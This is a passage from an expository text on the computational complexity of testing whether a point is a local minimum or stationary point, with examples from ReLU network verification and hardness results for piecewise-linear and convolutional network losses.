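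In that example there is only one possible multiplier. In the verification problem, the gradients of the active constraints are generally linearly dependent, so many sets of multipliers satisfy the KKT conditions, and the set the solver returns may fail to certify even a global optimum. Zhang and colleagues therefore search the valid sets for the one that maximizes the smallest eigenvalue. Across 100 ReLU networks, their bounds matched the exact answer in 95% of cases. The verification problem optimizes over the input, not the weights, so a successful certificate does not show whether training found the best weights.

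### How hard it is to test a point

All these tests rely on special structure. Without it, even checking whether a given point is a local minimum is co-NP-hard, as Katta Murty and Santosh Kabadi proved in 1987, so no method can always do it in polynomial time unless P = NP. This holds even for unconstrained polynomials of degree four. The difficulty arises where the Hessian is singular. For example, x⁴ + y⁴ − c·x²y² has zero gradient and zero Hessian at the origin for every c. The origin is a minimum if c is at most 2, but for c = 3 the function is −0.0001 at x = y = 0.1. We can work this out by hand for two variables, but no efficient general method is known for hundreds of variables with a coefficient for each pair.

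Checking whether the gradient is zero is easy for smooth functions, but the result of Tian and So mentioned earlier shows that the corresponding check can be hard for functions with kinks. They prove this by reducing 3-SAT, the standard hard problem of satisfying a list of logical clauses, to deciding whether a piecewise linear function has a downhill direction at a given point. The hardness result also holds for the training loss of small convolutional networks. For fully connected ReLU networks with one hidden layer, they give a practical test that is always correct close enough to a stationary point, provided the network's kinks satisfy a certain condition.

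*Parameterized Complexity of Stationarity Testing for Piecewise-Affine Functions and Shallow CNN Losses* (Ye, 2026) studies whether the test is manageable when the number of parameters d is small. It considers functions made of linear pieces, for which a point is a local minimum exactly when it has no downhill direction. For any fixed d, the test takes polynomial time in the length s of the function's description, but the exponent grows with d. Ye proves that the exponent must grow at least in proportion to d for any algorithm, even one that may also spend any amount of time that depends on d alone. Similar hardness holds for the losses of small convolutional networks with ReLU and max-pooling, where d is the number of trainable weights.

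The lower bound depends on an assumption about the problem of finding k points in a graph that are all connected to one another. Many earlier results of this type relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in 2026. Ye's assumption is weaker, and the refutation doesn't affect it. The best known algorithms for the graph problem have become faster, but their exponents still grow in proportion to k.

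These results describe the worst case over all functions of a given type, so they don't rule out a certificate for a particular network. In the two-point example, the certificate for the network with a neuron on each side consisted of two numbers.
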